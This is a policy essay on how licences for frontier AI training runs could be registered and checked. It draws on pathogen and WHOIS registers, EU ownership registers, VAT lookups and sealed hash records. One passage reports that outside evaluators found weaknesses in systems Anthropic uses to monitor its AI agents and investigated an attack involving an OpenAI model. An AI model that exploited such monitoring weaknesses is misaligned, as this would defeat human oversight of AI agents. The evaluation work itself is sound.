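In 2025 there were still 55 reading rooms, according to PolicyRisk's *EPA Seeks to Renew Chemical Accident Data Reporting Rules*. Primatech, a safety consultancy, reports that the EPA considered the rooms an unrealistic way for the public to get information and thought that communities near several plants needed to compare the plants. The agency therefore built an online tool with the less sensitive parts of the plans, such as the names of the chemicals and the accident history, while the scenarios stay in the reading rooms.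 The tool was available in January 2025, but in February 2026 the EPA proposed changes to it. The agency accepted comments until 11 May and has promised an update on the tool's status and the final rule.

Outsiders have partly filled the gap. Coming Clean, a campaign group, directs people to RMPmap.org and the Data Liberation Project for general information about the plants and their chemicals. If an agency releases records to anyone who asks, somebody can compile them into the searchable list that the agency decided against. The scenarios have not been compiled this way because the law keeps them out of ordinary records requests.

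The EPA also lets people enter an address and find out whether an accident at any plant might affect it. This works like a lookup-only registry. Residents get the answer that matters most to them, but a terrorist would have to guess addresses one at a time.

Reading rooms suit long documents whose value lies in their detail, such as Marlpit's safety case. They would not protect the compute cap, because a visitor could memorise "10^27" and repeat it outside.

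### Laboratories that the public cannot look up

Letters containing anthrax, sent to American journalists and senators in the autumn of 2001, killed five people. Congress responded in 2002 with a law that requires laboratories to register if they hold certain dangerous pathogens or toxins. The U.S. Code provides for a national database of registrants' names and locations and the agents they possess, use or transfer.

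The same law forbids federal agencies to release the registration and transfer documents in response to public-records requests, according to the National Select Agent Registry's *Freedom Of Information Act*. The ban also covers information derived from the documents if it would identify which pathogen a particular laboratory holds. Agencies have not often used this exemption. ProPublica's *42 USC 262a(h)(1)(C)*, part of a compilation based on data from 2008 and 2009, attributes 20 uses to the health department and five to the defence department. The programme publishes annual reports with general information, so the public can still follow it as a whole.

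The anthrax letters are weak evidence for keeping the register secret. The FBI concluded that they came from Bruce Ivins, an army laboratory scientist who worked with anthrax and died before he could stand trial. He already had access to anthrax through his work, so he didn't need a register to find it. Secrecy protects against outsiders who want to know which building to break into, and I know of no such theft before the law.

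Outsiders can check very little in a closed register. They can work out where much of the research happens, because scientists publish papers about the organisms they study, but they cannot tell whether a laboratory has registered everything it holds. In 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland tested supposedly dead anthrax samples it had received from an army site in Utah and found live anthrax. The army had been sending such samples to other laboratories for about a decade.

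An open register would not have caught every failure either. In 2014, staff clearing out a storeroom near Washington found old vials of smallpox virus that nobody had registered.

Model weights resemble pathogens in that a thief needs only one copy, so the place where Marlpit keeps them deserves some of the same protection. But a laboratory may store anthrax at one address for decades, while Marlpit might keep unreleased weights at Harrow Fen for only a few months.

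## What is lost when an open register is closed?

Congress kept the American laboratory register secret from the start, so nobody knows what outsiders would have found in it. Two other registers allow a comparison of before and after. Until 2018 anyone could look up who had registered a web domain, and until 2022 EU law entitled anyone to look up who really owned a company. Both closed to the public because open access conflicted with privacy rights, and people with a good reason could apply for the data instead. Applicants have recovered some individual entries, but they can no longer search freely for connections they did not already suspect.

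### Domain names before and after 2018

A registrar, the company that sells a web domain such as example.com, records the buyer's name, address, telephone number and email. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's names, required registrars to answer free queries about these records through a service called WHOIS. Each query had to name a domain, but security firms queried millions of domains and kept the answers, so they could search their copy by owner.

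A week before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018, ICANN told registrars to redact the personal details of people the law protected, unless those people agreed to publication. It let registrars do the same for everyone else.

Lu, Liu and colleagues measured the effect in *From WHOIS to WHOWAS*, using 1.2 billion records of 267 million domains that a security company collected in 2018 and 2019. A registrar that redacts its records replaces thousands of different names with one phrase, such as "redacted for privacy", so the researchers' software looked for companies whose entries had stopped varying. By that test, 124 of 143 large registrars and registries (the organisations that run whole endings such as .org) were redacting at scale. Of the 88 with enough non-European records to compare, 80 redacted those too, although European domains made up only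 12% of the data. One large registrar told the researchers that treating all its customers alike was easier than working out in a week whom the law covered.

Interisle's *WHOIS Contact Data Availability and Registrant Classification Study* (2021) found that the domain name industry had redacted contact details for 57.3% of domains, though only perhaps 11.5% belonged to individuals whom the GDPR protects. Many other owners used services that list a stand-in's details, so outsiders could not identify 86.5% of owners in all.

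Lu and colleagues also searched 4,304 papers from five computer-security and internet-measurement conferences and found 51 that used WHOIS records. Of these, 35 relied on fields that registrars now redact, mostly the owner's contact details and email address. An investigator who had found one fraudulent site could use its owner's email address to find the owner's other sites. Once thousands of unrelated domains shared the same placeholder address, this method would group harmless sites with criminal ones. Other researchers used the addresses to warn owners about security holes, in one case for 24,000 domains. The remaining 16 papers needed only fields that stayed public, such as the registration date.

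These counts measure how much researchers relied on the data, not how many criminals escaped because of the redaction. Some investigators complained that tracing an attack now took much longer, while others found the remaining data good enough. A survey that Lu and colleagues cite found that registrars had refused more than 70% of requests to see redacted records, for reasons such as the lack of a court order. Investigators who had been refused were probably more likely to answer the survey, so the true share may be lower.

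### Asking for one record at a time

In November 2023 ICANN opened a central service where people with a legitimate interest can request a redacted record. Registrars join voluntarily and decide each request themselves. The GNSO is the ICANN body that makes policy for domain endings such as .com. Its *RDRS Standing Committee Findings Report* (2025) covers users' searches up to the end of June 2025.

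| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Searches for a domain | 32,690 |
| Domain not found | 3,294 |
| Domain ending outside the service, such as a national one | 13,528 |
| Registrar not taking part | 7,812 |
| Search that could lead to a request | 8,056 |
| Requests made | 3,264 |
| Requests approved in full | 837 |

About one search in 39 therefore ended with the full data. Some users were only looking around, and others gave up on the form.

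Users made more than 3,700 requests during the two-year pilot, which ended on 30 November 2025 (ICANN, 2026). Registrars approved 26% and denied 55%. In the other 19%, they released part of the data or the data was already public. The participating registrars managed 60% of eligible domains at the peak in February 2025 and 46% at the end.

Not every request that registrars denied was a good one. By June 2025 they had cited the law as a reason for denial 651 times and an incomplete request 639 times, although these counts include some test requests from the launch. Tucows, a large registrar, reports in its *Tiered Access update* that it denied only 6% of the 116 requests it handled in the last four months of 2025 and disclosed data in 60%. Many of the rest presumably lapsed when applicants did not answer its follow-up questions. Tucows had left ICANN's service earlier that year, complaining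 that it had to record as denials misdirected questions, such as a domain owner asking for help. However, Tucows has an interest in appearing helpful, and Murphy (2025), in *RDRS may not be dead*, reports that it charges most commercial users at least $3,000 a year, which must discourage some of them from asking.

Even a quick and generous service would not restore the access the researchers had. Applicants must name a domain and explain why they want its owner's details, so they cannot ask for every domain that one person owns. The project that warned domain owners covered 24,000 domains, more than six times the number of requests ICANN's pilot received. Applicants also reveal their suspicions to the registrar, and the suspect is the registrar's customer. Police can mark a request as confidential, and did so for 413 of 496 requests, but other applicants cannot.

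A permissioned registry would also have to verify who its readers were. ICANN's *GAC Discussion on Registration Data Issues* (2026), a transcript of a June meeting, describes a policy published in May that requires registrars to answer urgent police requests within 24 hours, for example when somebody's life is at risk, though they can still refuse. The rule depends on a way to confirm that the applicant is a police officer, which ICANN did not yet have. An American official told the meeting that this was very hard and had no perfect solution, and ICANN was planning tests with the FBI and Interpol. A training-licence registry would find it easier to verify a few dozen states and operators, but harder to accredit journalists, who have no equivalent of Interpol to vouch for them.

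### Who really owns a company

A company's beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls it, whatever names appear on the paperwork. In 2018 the EU required member states to let anyone see who that person was, but the EU Court of Justice struck down the requirement in November 2022. According to the court's press release, *Anti-money-laundering directive* (2022), public access interfered with fundamental rights more than was strictly necessary or proportionate to its aim. According to PwC's *EU money laundering directive*, the judges also worried that anyone could keep the published data and pass it on, which made abuse more damaging for the owners.

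The case came from Luxembourg, which suspended public access to its register on the day of the ruling, according to Mondaq. The register's website let visitors look up a company but not a person. For OpenLux, an investigation published in 2021, *Le Monde* and other newspapers had copied the register, made it searchable by owner and compared the names with other records.

Outsiders also find mistakes in open registers. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness reported that Britain's register of company owners, which is still open, listed about 4,000 owners under the age of two and five people who supposedly controlled more than 6,000 companies between them. Parliament has since given the registrar powers to question and reject entries.

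In the EU, a 2024 directive replaced public access with a test of "legitimate interest". Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules* explains that states must presume this interest for journalists, campaign groups and academics whose work concerns money laundering or the crimes behind it. These readers get general access to the register and do not have to justify each search. The organisation had argued for this in *Legitimate interest 2.0*. That paper argues that deciding requests case by case takes up applicants' and officials' time and is open to abuse, and it cites Germany's practice in 2018 as a warning.

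General access for these readers could again make possible much of the work newspapers did with Luxembourg's data, if states grant it. States had to do so by 10 July 2025, according to eucrim's *New Anti-Money Laundering Directive (AMLD 6)*, and two months later the European Commission warned 11 countries that had not confirmed their compliance (Law360, 2025). Kyckr (2025), a company that sells access to business registers, found that 23 of the 27 member states had made access lawful for people with a legitimate interest. In practice, only 12 of the 27 registers (44.4%) were open to everyone the directive covers. Others admitted only residents of the country or the EU, along with authorities and businesses that must check their customers, and some had suspended all access. Journalists and researchers from outside the EU were therefore among the most likely to be shut out. There seems to be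 no EU-wide count of individual refusals.

National rules were still changing in 2026:

- Czechia closed its public register on 17 December 2025 until it had set up the new procedures, according to Kyckr (2026).
- Estonia has limited access since 10 July 2026 to people authorised by its finance ministry. The e-Business Register's *Change in access to beneficial ownership data from 10 July 2026* applies the limit to single searches and automated ones alike.
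- Malta introduced three levels of access on the same day, one of them for people who can show a legitimate interest, as Mifsud Advocates (2026) describe.
- Italy has also adopted a legitimate-interest test, but Mondaq expects a further ruling by the EU Court of Justice to decide how far access extends.

States also had until 10 November 2026 to start answering requests within 12 working days. If a request were granted, that would be quick enough for a journalist following a 120-day training run.

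Although the directive restricted who can read the registers, Transparency International EU's *EU legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026) concludes that the 2024 package strengthens transparency overall, because states must keep the data accurate, store it in machine-readable form and connect their registers better across borders. Officials are to take over much of the error-checking that outsiders used to do, but it is too early to tell whether they will find as many errors.

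The United States never opened its database of company owners to the public. Under a 2021 law, most companies had to report their owners to the Treasury, which could share the data with law enforcement and, if a customer agreed, with the customer's bank. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, so only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report. Outsiders who objected could not cite cases from the data, because they had never been able to search it.

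### What the closures protected

Both closures benefited individuals. Spammers, marketing firms and fraudsters used WHOIS to find people's contact details. According to Interisle, the share of domains behind a privacy or proxy service rose from 20.1% in 2013 to 29.2% in 2020, which suggests that many owners disliked being listed. Redaction gave the same protection to people who had not arranged it themselves, but the protection was imperfect. When Lu and colleagues registered domains and wrote to themselves through the registrars' contact forms, the messages went to the owner's real address, and replying would reveal it. Nobody seems to have measured how much spam, fraud or harassment either closure prevented.

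Closing a register also does not remove old copies. Lu and colleagues used data that included records collected before the redaction, and the security company still had those records afterwards. An issuer can open a closed registry later, but it cannot recall what readers have copied from an open one.

This privacy argument mostly does not apply to a training licence, because the GDPR does not protect companies' data and TL-0417 names no individual. Marlpit's commercial and security reasons for secrecy support hiding the compute cap and the sites, but they give little support for hiding the holder's name or the licence's status.

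### Could anything replace public readers?

Suppose State A opens its registry only to operators and other states. A minister wants Tallow AI to succeed, so a senior official grants it a licence for 10^27 FLOP against the advice of the regulator's reviewers. Fennick Cloud's lookup would confirm the licence, as it would any improper grant. The official could hide the problem by filing an entry that looks like any other. Or he could leave the licence off the list that other readers see and have the registry confirm it only when Fennick asks.

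Published totals would reveal neither. If State A received 16 applications that year and granted 12 when it should have granted 11, its approval rate would be 75% instead of 69%. The figures would look even more ordinary if the official left Tallow out. Totals are better for judging a whole system. ICANN's monthly figures let outsiders see that registrars were leaving its service and requests were falling, although the figures also counted misdirected questions as denials.

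*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining public summaries with fuller reports to regulators and trusted third parties. It concerns companies' use of unreleased models, where compute figures could reveal strategy to rivals. In that scheme the regulator checks the company, but here the regulator has something to hide, so the third party would have to be independent of it.

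An independent auditor could open Tallow's file and read the reviewers' advice. If the auditor picked three of the 12 licences at random and recognised a bad grant half the time, the chance of catching Tallow's would be 12.5%. Reading all 12 would raise it to 50%, and an auditor could probably read every frontier licence that any country issues. But the auditor would miss a licence left off the list, unless operators also handed over their own records of every licence they had relied on.

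The auditor's access matters as much as the number of files. The NRC's reviewers had given a satisfactory rating to the regulator that granted GAO's investigators a licence for an empty unit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent attempts to put outside evaluators inside AI companies. In March 2026 an employee of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent three weeks probing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or directly access data on the relevant infrastructure, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The paper therefore recommends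 that access rights be agreed in advance and that companies give reasons whenever they refuse information.

Access logs record who opened which file, and when. They would expose a careless grant more easily than a corrupt one, because they could show that nobody had opened Tallow's safety case before the regulator approved it. In this example the reviewers did read it, so the log would look normal. The log could still reveal an unlisted licence, because it would record Fennick's query for a number that appeared nowhere else. But if State A's regulator kept the only copy of the log, the official could delete that entry.

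Logs would also record the people checking on the regulator. In the Luxembourg case, the adviser to the EU court objected that readers could search the register without giving their names. Identifying readers helps protect owners from misuse, but it would also let State A's officials see which journalist was asking about Tallow. The police evidently had the same concern when they marked most of their domain requests as confidential.

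A right of appeal would help a journalist who already suspected something. She could ask for Tallow's record and, if the regulator refused, appeal to a court or tribunal. Winning might get her only the entry, which looks normal, unless the tribunal could also release the reviewers' advice. She would also need to meet the formal conditions. ICANN's *gTLD Registration Data Disclosure Requirements Post‑Registration Data Policy* (2026) counted 77 complaints between September 2025 and March 2026 about requests for redacted data. ICANN closed 47 as out of scope, some because the complainant gave no evidence of having made a request, and investigated the registrar in 26. An appeal that took longer than four months would end after Tallow had finished training.

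If an auditor did find the bad grant, State A would want to keep it out of the published report. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues propose a rule for the same conflict between an AI company and its evaluators. The company sees the report before publication and has a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. The evaluators keep editorial control, so the company cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and they state whether any redaction materially affects their conclusions. Under such a rule, State A could remove Tallow's name, cap and sites, but not the finding that the regulator had overruled its reviewers on one of its 12 licences. The auditor would state whether the missing details materially affected the conclusion.

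The rule would be harder to enforce against a government than against a company. A company agrees to it by contract, but State A could declare the whole report secret. The paper proposes taking particularly serious or unresolved concerns to a government body, but here the government is responsible for the problem. The auditor would therefore need the right to report to someone else, such as State A's parliament or the other states in the scheme.

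The wording of the redaction rule would also matter. Registrars had no scandal to hide, but they had a week to follow a vague instruction, and they redacted about five times as many domains as the GDPR seems to have required. A list of the fields that State A may remove would leave officials less room to be overly cautious or to use caution as an excuse.

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish at least every three months. If Tallow started training the day after one report came out, the next would appear around day 90 of a 120-day run. That would leave about a month to stop the run, provided the auditor had examined the licence as soon as State A granted it.

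## Can a licence be checked without opening the whole registry?

Fennick Cloud only needs a reliable answer about one licence, which it can get without browsing the registry. An issuer can provide that answer and keep most of the record private, as long as licence numbers are hard to guess and strangers cannot make unlimited queries. It can also publish a fingerprint of each record so that outsiders can later tell whether anyone has changed the record. This scheme is more complicated than either an open registry or a permissioned one.

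### A confidential registry with a public portal

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), written for the research group Convergence Analysis, sets out the fullest proposal of this kind. Developers would have to register a frontier model with the national government before releasing it, then confirm or update the entry twice a year. The entry would cover the model's size, training compute, data, hardware, security and test results. Only approved officials could read it. The "sole exception" would be a portal where anyone could check whether a model was registered.

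The plan needs a portal because it relies on customers for enforcement. A company that used an unregistered frontier model in its business would face a fine, so developers who failed to register would lose sales. McKernon and colleagues compare this with the duty of American pharmacies to check that a prescription for a controlled drug comes from a licensed practitioner. A pharmacist doesn't need a list of all practitioners to do this.

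Several of their reasons for keeping the rest confidential concern theft, sabotage and races between developers, and they add that test results could show criminals how to misuse a model. Their other reasons are practical. A private registry raises fewer legal questions, meets less resistance from developers and attracts less public scrutiny, so a government could set it up faster. For a registry of licences, less scrutiny would be a drawback, because officials would be deciding who gets permission.

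McKernon and colleagues deliberately leave licensing out. They think it suits mature industries, where regulators know which precautions work, and that safety testing for AI is not yet that mature. Licensing now would slow model releases and enforce rules whose effects are poorly understood, though a registry could support licences later.

That choice limits how far their portal can serve as a model. A developer would register shortly before release, so a search by name would reveal little that the company was not about to advertise. But a developer needs a training licence months earlier. If the portal allowed the same search for licences, Quern AI could look up its rival Marlpit every Monday and learn of permission for a new run within a week of its being granted.

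The proposal is also inconsistent about how much the public could search. Besides the portal, it includes a "publicly available and easily searchable database" of registered models, each with a unique identifier. This could mean the portal, which answers one question at a time, but the example given is the US drug regulator's database of approved medicines, which people can browse. A browsable list would do little harm if it covered only released models, but a list of training licences would be an open registry.

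### Who has to check, and how often

The idea goes back to *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), which contrasted its confidential registry with the public database in the draft EU AI Act and argued that some commercial details deserve protection. Under that proposal, customers would ask the developer for evidence that it had registered. A dishonest developer could forge that evidence. The 2024 portal would prevent this by letting customers ask the registry directly.

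Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, wants disclosure to the government only, and compares this to tax. She suggests that a customer's software might check a model's registration every time it sends the model a request, so that suspending the registration would work as an off-switch. She leaves open whether a company that downloads a model and runs it internally should also have to check.

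The same question matters for training. At an even pace, Marlpit would use about 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP a day under TL-0417. If Fennick and Osier checked the licence only on 1 March, a later suspension would not stop the run. If they checked once a day, Marlpit could get up to a day's compute after the suspension, almost as much as the EU's threshold for a whole model. Hourly checks would cut that maximum to about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

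Under the scheme in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and its compute supplier would verify the notice before granting access to large-scale compute. The board thinks this is technically feasible and could support a licensing system, though it leaves the political obstacles aside. New York has opened a portal where large developers register, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. But buying an ordinary AI application does not by itself bring a business under the developer rules, so the law does not enlist customers as the two proposals by Hadfield and her co-authors would.

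### How the EU checks a VAT number

European companies already use a lookup of this kind. A business that sells to a business in another EU country can often leave value-added tax (VAT) off the invoice if the buyer has a valid VAT number. The seller enters the number on a public website, the VAT Information Exchange System (VIES), which queries the buyer's national tax database and displays the answer. The European Union's *Check a VAT number (VIES)* explains that VIES is a search engine and has no database of its own. An "invalid" result can mean that the number does not exist, that its registration is unfinished, or that it has not been activated for cross-border trade.

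A check on a valid VAT number can return the holder's name and address, but countries disclose different amounts. The European Commission's *VIES on-the-Web Privacy Statement* notes that Germany withholds both, while Spain only confirms a name and address that the user already has. Spain's approach is enough for Fennick, which already has the details from Marlpit's order.

A training-licence lookup could copy VIES, the EU's system for checking VAT numbers, which leaves each country's records in that country's own database. Osier Data would enter the licence number in a shared portal, and the result would come from State A's registry. A thief who broke into the portal would find no central store of licences. However, the portal's operators could not correct a false entry, just as the European Commission, which runs VIES, cannot change a national VAT registration.

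VIES also has weaknesses that would matter more for a frontier training run. National databases go offline for backups, and a change in a company's status may take time to appear. Operators would need a rule to refuse compute whenever the registry doesn't respond, or Tallow AI could present a forged licence during an outage. Fraudsters have also exploited the VAT system. The European Commission's *VAT identification numbers* warns businesses about official-looking offers to obtain a valid number in return for an advance payment, and states that only tax administrations can issue one.

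The EU advises sellers to keep a record of their VAT number checks, since they may have to prove later that they made them. VIES, the EU's system for checking VAT numbers, can supply a consultation number as proof. But Oracle's *Requester Information Processing Option*, which documents business software, shows that the software gets one only if it can supply the user's own VAT number. An operator checking an AI training licence would probably accept a similar condition, since proof of the check would protect it if the licence turned out to be forged. A journalist might prefer to check anonymously and do without the proof.

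### What a lookup still gives away

Licence numbers issued in order reveal how many licences exist. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians used the serial numbers on captured German tanks to estimate production. They estimated that Germany made 246 tanks a month between June 1940 and September 1942, while conventional intelligence had estimated about 1,400. German records later showed that the actual figure was 245.

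If someone has seen k licence numbers, chosen at random, and the highest is m, the best simple estimate of the total is

m(1 + 1/k) − 1

If a rival finds the numbers 19, 40, 42 and 60 in court papers and leaked contracts, the formula gives an estimate of 60 × 1.25 − 1 = 74 licences. The 56 unseen numbers below 60 make an average gap of 14, and the gap above 60 is probably similar. With only four numbers, the estimate is rough, and the true total could plausibly be as high as 127. A developer could learn more from its own licences. If it received TL-0417 in January and TL-0431 in March, it would know that the issuer had granted 13 others in between.

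A lookup makes counting even easier, because anyone could try all 10,000 numbers in the format TL-0417 and note which were live. The Commission blocks addresses that send VIES large numbers of invalid VAT numbers, but a user could spread the queries over many addresses. If each licence number were instead twenty random letters and digits, there would be about 1.3 × 10^31 combinations, so nobody could find a live licence by guessing, and one licence number would reveal nothing about the others.

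Someone who obtained a real licence number could still learn a lot from yes-or-no answers. To find Marlpit's cap, a rival could ask whether a job of 10^26 FLOP fits under TL-0417, then whether one of 10^27 does, and keep narrowing the range. If the cap could be anywhere between 10^24 and 10^28 FLOP, ten well-chosen questions would find it to within 1%. By asking every day whether the licence was active, the rival could also learn when State A suspended it. The registry should therefore accept questions only from the operators named in the licence and alert Marlpit to each question. The Commission treats repeated checks of the same VAT number on one day as abuse, but an operator has a good reason to repeat its checks, so a fixed daily limit would not suit a training run.

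Whoever answers the questions also learns something about the person asking. TL-0417 names Fennick and Osier, so State A already knows that they supply Marlpit. But if Marlpit sought quotes from five operators and each checked the licence, State A would also learn about the three that Marlpit turned down. The staff of an international portal could see which operators in every country were about to sell large amounts of compute, and to whom. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues security certificates for websites, shut down a lookup service in 2025 partly because the queries revealed which sites people were visiting.

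Operators could avoid most registry queries by checking a digital signature. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence that an AI chip would read directly. The issuer would sign it with a private key that nobody else holds. The chip would detect counterfeits using the matching public key, stored in memory that nobody can modify. Research on such chips is at an early stage, but Fennick's staff could run the same check with ordinary software.

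However, a signature remains valid after the issuer withdraws the licence. State A could address this by signing permits that last only a day and refusing to renew them after a suspension. Marlpit would collect each permit and pass it to Fennick, so Fennick would never have to contact the registry. But a fault in State A's signing system would halt a lawful run the next morning.

### Sealing a record before anyone can read it

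State A could also use a hash, the calculation that CITES uses to disguise permit numbers, to show that nobody has altered a licence. On the day it granted TL-0417, it would calculate the hash of the whole record and publish only the result. Once it published the record, perhaps a year later, anyone could repeat the calculation. If an official had raised the cap from 4 × 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP in the meantime, the two hashes would not match.

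A rival could recover a licence record from its bare hash by hashing guesses until one matched. With 50 possible developers, 30 plausible caps and 365 start dates, there are only 547,500 combinations, and a laptop could try them all in about a second. The real record has more fields, but the wording of the conditions may be standard and few sites are large enough for a frontier run. State A can prevent this by adding a long random secret to the record before calculating the hash. With a secret of 128 random bits, a rival would have to try about 3.4 × 10^38 values for each guess at the record. Marlpit would give the secret to its operators along with the parts of the licence they need, and State A would publish it when it opened the record.

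Fields that open at different times each need their own hash and their own secret. If the cap's hash had no secret, 30 guesses would be enough to find the cap. Separate hashes would also let Fennick check its own share of the compute without seeing Osier's.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) applies related methods to the training itself. An engineer submits a model, a dataset and settings to a platform, which records hashes and signatures as it trains the model. A verifier can then check whether the finished model and its paperwork belong together. The prototype handles only simple tasks on tables and images, far simpler than a frontier training run. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects cryptographic audit trails to come before verification built into chips, which would take several years to install widely enough.

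A seal proves only that the record has not changed. A false record can also have a valid hash, so the seal cannot show whether State A had reviewed Marlpit's safety plan or whether Marlpit stayed under its cap.

Seals would be more useful if the law forbade operators to accept a licence unless its seal had been published. An official could then no longer keep a licence off the public list and have the registry confirm it when Fennick asked. Web browsers enforce a similar rule. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued website certificates, and created a false one for Google. Since 2018 Google's Chrome browser has required new certificates from public issuers to come with evidence that they appear in public logs, where a company can look for certificates in its name that it never requested.

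State A might still show Fennick one list of seals and everyone else another. To prevent this, it could publish a hash of the entire list each day, calculated partly from the previous day's hash. Operators, journalists and other states could then compare the hashes they had received. Deleting or backdating an old seal would change every later hash.

The seals would reveal how many licences State A had granted, and roughly when. Publishing them in monthly batches would blur the dates, but developers would have to wait up to a month to use a new licence. Adding dummy seals would hide the total, but it would also stop outsiders from noticing an excess licence.

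### A schedule for TL-0417

The seals allow a record to be opened in stages. The schedule below shows which fields the public, the operators named in the licence, and the states in the scheme can each see. It covers the specimen's fields and a few others that would make it more useful. States see everything except the security level.

| Field | Who sees it, and when | Precedent | Strongest objection |
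|---|---|---|---|
| Seals | Public at once, in monthly batches | Public logs list website certificates | Rivals can count the licences |
| Issuer | Public at once | The Commission tells businesses who may issue VAT numbers | Where a country has one developer, the issuer's name identifies the holder |
| Holder | Public at once, with the seal | The EU trial register names a sponsor at the first decision | Rivals learn that a run is coming |
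| Reasons for the grant, and the evaluator's name | Public at once, with the seal | Open company registers let journalists trace links between officials and firms | Officials may write empty phrases, as drug companies did with "investigational drug" |
| Safety conditions, without figures | Public at once, with the seal | New York makes large developers publish their safety frameworks | Readers cannot tell a strict condition from a weak one |
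| Status | Public at once | The EU trial register shows suspensions when authorities order them | Marlpit may hide a problem rather than let rivals see it stop |
| Dates | Operators at once; public after the run | The EU carbon registry delays details of transfers | Evaluators and local services have less time to prepare |
| Compute cap | Each operator sees its own share at once; public when Marlpit releases the model, or six months after the run if that is sooner | New York requires a report on a model by the time of its release | Many developers withhold compute figures even after release |
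| Compute supplied | States during the run; public with the cap | The EU carbon registry shows a plant's emissions beside its allowances | Rivals can estimate how efficiently Marlpit uses its chips |
| Operators and sites | Each operator sees its own entry at once; public once the weights have moved | The American pathogen register keeps locations secret | One careless state could expose a site while the weights are there |
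| Licence number | Operators only | CITES publishes codes in place of permit numbers | Outsiders need another reference, though the seal can serve |
| Security level | State A only; other states see "meets the conditions" | The IAEA can study sensitive designs without taking copies away | State B has to trust State A |
| Refused applications | States only | Wassenaar members share export refusals in confidence | The public cannot see a pattern of unfair refusals |

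The safety conditions need editing because they can reveal the cap. TL-0417 requires an independent evaluation after every 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a reader of the full wording would know that the run was larger than that. The wording "independent evaluation at regular intervals" reveals much less. The public could read the exact interval when the cap was published, and the seal would show that State A had not replaced it with a stricter one in the meantime.

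If the status is published at once, a developer that fears losing its lead may conceal a fault. This is a serious objection, but hiding the dates and the cap weakens it. Quern would see that Marlpit had stopped, but not how far the run had got or how large it was meant to be, so Quern would find it harder to tell whether a sprint was worthwhile.

The cap needs a fixed publication date because Marlpit might never release the model. EMA avoided tying publication to a drug's approval for the same reason. It later moved away from optional delays, which suggests that State A's law should set the timing for every licence and not let officials grant exemptions. If software sends each reader the permitted fields, a bug could still publish a cap too early, and nobody could take it back.

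### Three cases under three designs

In the mixed design, the registry follows this schedule, and operators must check both the licence and its seal before supplying compute.

| Case | Open registry | Permissioned registry | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallow forges a licence | Osier catches it if it checks, but Tallow has real entries to copy | Osier catches it if it checks | Osier catches it if it checks, and Tallow has less to copy |
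| An official favours Tallow | Public sees the whole entry, unless the official leaves it off the list | Only operators and other states can object, and an unlisted licence escapes them too | Public sees the name and reasons within a month, and the cap later |
| Quern times its own run | Learns the size and dates in advance | Learns nothing, unless it is an operator or has a friend in one of the states | Learns that Marlpit has a licence, but not its size or dates |

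If Tallow sent Osier a forged licence for 10^27 FLOP, Osier would calculate the hash of its share, find no matching seal and refuse the order. The hash would also fail to match if someone had altered a digit on a real licence. A lookup in an open or permissioned registry would catch both frauds too, so the seal adds little except that Osier could check it without asking State A. None of the designs would stop Tallow from posing as Marlpit with a stolen licence and its secrets, so Osier would still have to confirm who its customer was. Nor would any of them help if Osier skipped the check, as GAO's sellers of radioactive material did, so there needs to be a penalty for failing to check.

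The favoured developer is harder to catch. Suppose the official grants Tallow a licence against the reviewers' advice. In an open registry, the public would see Tallow's name, cap and dates, but might not learn why the licence was granted. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) found that Canada's public register of government AI systems emphasised what the systems could do and the efficiency they promised, but left administrative processes and institutional capacity largely unclear. A reader of State A's open registry could likewise learn every technical detail of Tallow's run without learning that the official had overruled the reviewers.

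The mixed design publishes the reasons and the evaluator's name, and the seal stops the official from rewriting them after a journalist calls. He could still write reasons that only sound convincing, so an auditor would have to compare them with the reviewers' file. The public would also learn some details later than with an open registry. A cap of 10^27 FLOP for an obscure company would startle some readers, but they might not see the figure until six months after a 120-day run. That delay matters less if the company's name alone arouses suspicion, since any company on the list has permission for a frontier run.

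The mixed design guards better against a dishonest official than against a dishonest government, which could order Fennick to supply Tallow without a licence.

Finally, Quern wants to decide when to start its next model. An open registry would give it about seven months' warning of Marlpit's release. In the mixed design, it would see only that Marlpit had received a licence. Suppose developers may start training at any time in the year after a grant, runs last two to six months, and release follows three months after a run ends. Marlpit's model could then appear five to 21 months after the grant. Quern could narrow that range with satellite images and news of Marlpit's chip purchases, but it can already do that without a registry.

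A rival that is also Marlpit's operator would still see its own share of the licence. To hide even that, Marlpit would have to rent from a company that does not train frontier models.
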